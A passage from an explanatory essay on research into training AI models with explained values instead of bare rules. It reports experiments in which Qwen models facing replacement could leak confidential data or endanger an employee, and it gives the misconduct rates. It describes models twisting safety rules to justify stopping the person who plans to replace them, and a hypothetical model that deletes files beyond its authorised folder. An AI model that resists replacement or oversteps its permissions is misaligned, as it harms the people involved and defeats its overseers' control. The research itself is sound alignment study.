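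The researchers trained two openly available models on documents discussing this description, then on short conversations in which an assistant followed it. In the test, each model handled a company's email, learned that it might be replaced, and could try to prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. Nothing in the short conversations closely resembled this scenario. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the models on only the conversations, including written-out reasoning.

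| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning only | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row matters because it already includes reasons. Adding the documents improved Qwen2.5's results enormously, but most of Qwen3's improvement came without them. When the researchers trained Qwen3 on many more conversations with reasoning, up to 80,000, its misconduct rate fell close to zero with or without the documents. The documents may therefore mainly reduce how many examples a model needs. With them, Qwen3 did as well on about a tenth as many of these conversations. A harder test might reveal a lasting difference, because rates this close to zero leave little room for improvement.

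Li and colleagues also compared explanations with more detailed rules. They wrote three versions of the same five rules. One listed only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many narrower rules. The second and third were equally long, and each model received the same amount of training. Explaining the values and dividing the rules both reduced misconduct compared with the five rules alone.

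Lengthening the list of rules helped, so the experiment doesn't show that such a list is useless. But explanations were better at reducing one failing, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. For example, a model might reason that its duty to protect the company requires it to stop the employee who plans to replace it. With the five rules alone, this reasoning appeared 20% of the time in Qwen2.5 and 6% in Qwen3. The narrower rules reduced these figures to 12% and 2%, and the explanations reduced them to 2% and 0%.

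Fuller would have expected this, since someone who knows what a rule is for has less room to twist its words. But the researchers wrote the rules in the experiment to address a few related temptations they already had in mind. We can't tell from the result whether explanations would still work better than narrower rules in a field that nobody had considered.

Anthropic or people in its research programmes carried out both studies, testing methods they had developed themselves, and some researchers, including Kutasov, worked on both. The second study is therefore not an independent check on the first. However, Li and colleagues used another company's models and released their code, which makes their work easier to repeat. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may work differently elsewhere. They tested mainly small and medium-sized models, and they can't rule out harmful conduct in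 situations their tests don't cover.

### Where the reasons came from

In both studies, people supplied the reasons. Models wrote most of the documents, stories and conversations, but they worked from a constitution or description that already stated what mattered and why. Neither study trained a model on purposes it had inferred itself from a body of norms. The experiments therefore support the claim that explanations can help instill values in a model, but leave open whether a model could find the right explanations by itself.

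The description with five unexplained rules comes closest to testing the norm-based approach. A model that could work out the point of each rule and act on it should have done nearly as well without the explanations, but the models did worse. This is weak evidence against the approach, because nobody asked the models to look for the rules' purposes, and more capable models might find them unprompted.

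A direct experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give a model a set of rules, have it write an explanation for each, and train one copy on those explanations and another on explanations from the people who wrote the rules. They could then test both copies in situations the rules don't mention. If the copies behaved equally well, the reasons the model inferred would be good enough to replace the original ones, at least for those rules.

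Better value loading would also make a bad inference more harmful, because the machine would act reliably on whatever reasons it received. If a machine only believes, mistakenly, that the town banned food vans for hygiene, it will answer a few questions wrongly. If training also makes it care about hygiene, it may start closing market stalls.

Knowing a norm doesn't guarantee acting on it, even when the norm is much simpler, such as doing only what people have authorised. Suppose a company lets a model tidy one shared folder, and the model also deletes files in another. When someone asks, it correctly explains why an assistant shouldn't exceed its authority.

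The company would still have to find out whether the model misread its limits or identified them correctly and crossed them anyway. Clearer instructions might be enough to fix a misreading, but if the model identified the limits correctly, its developers would have to change how it acts on them.
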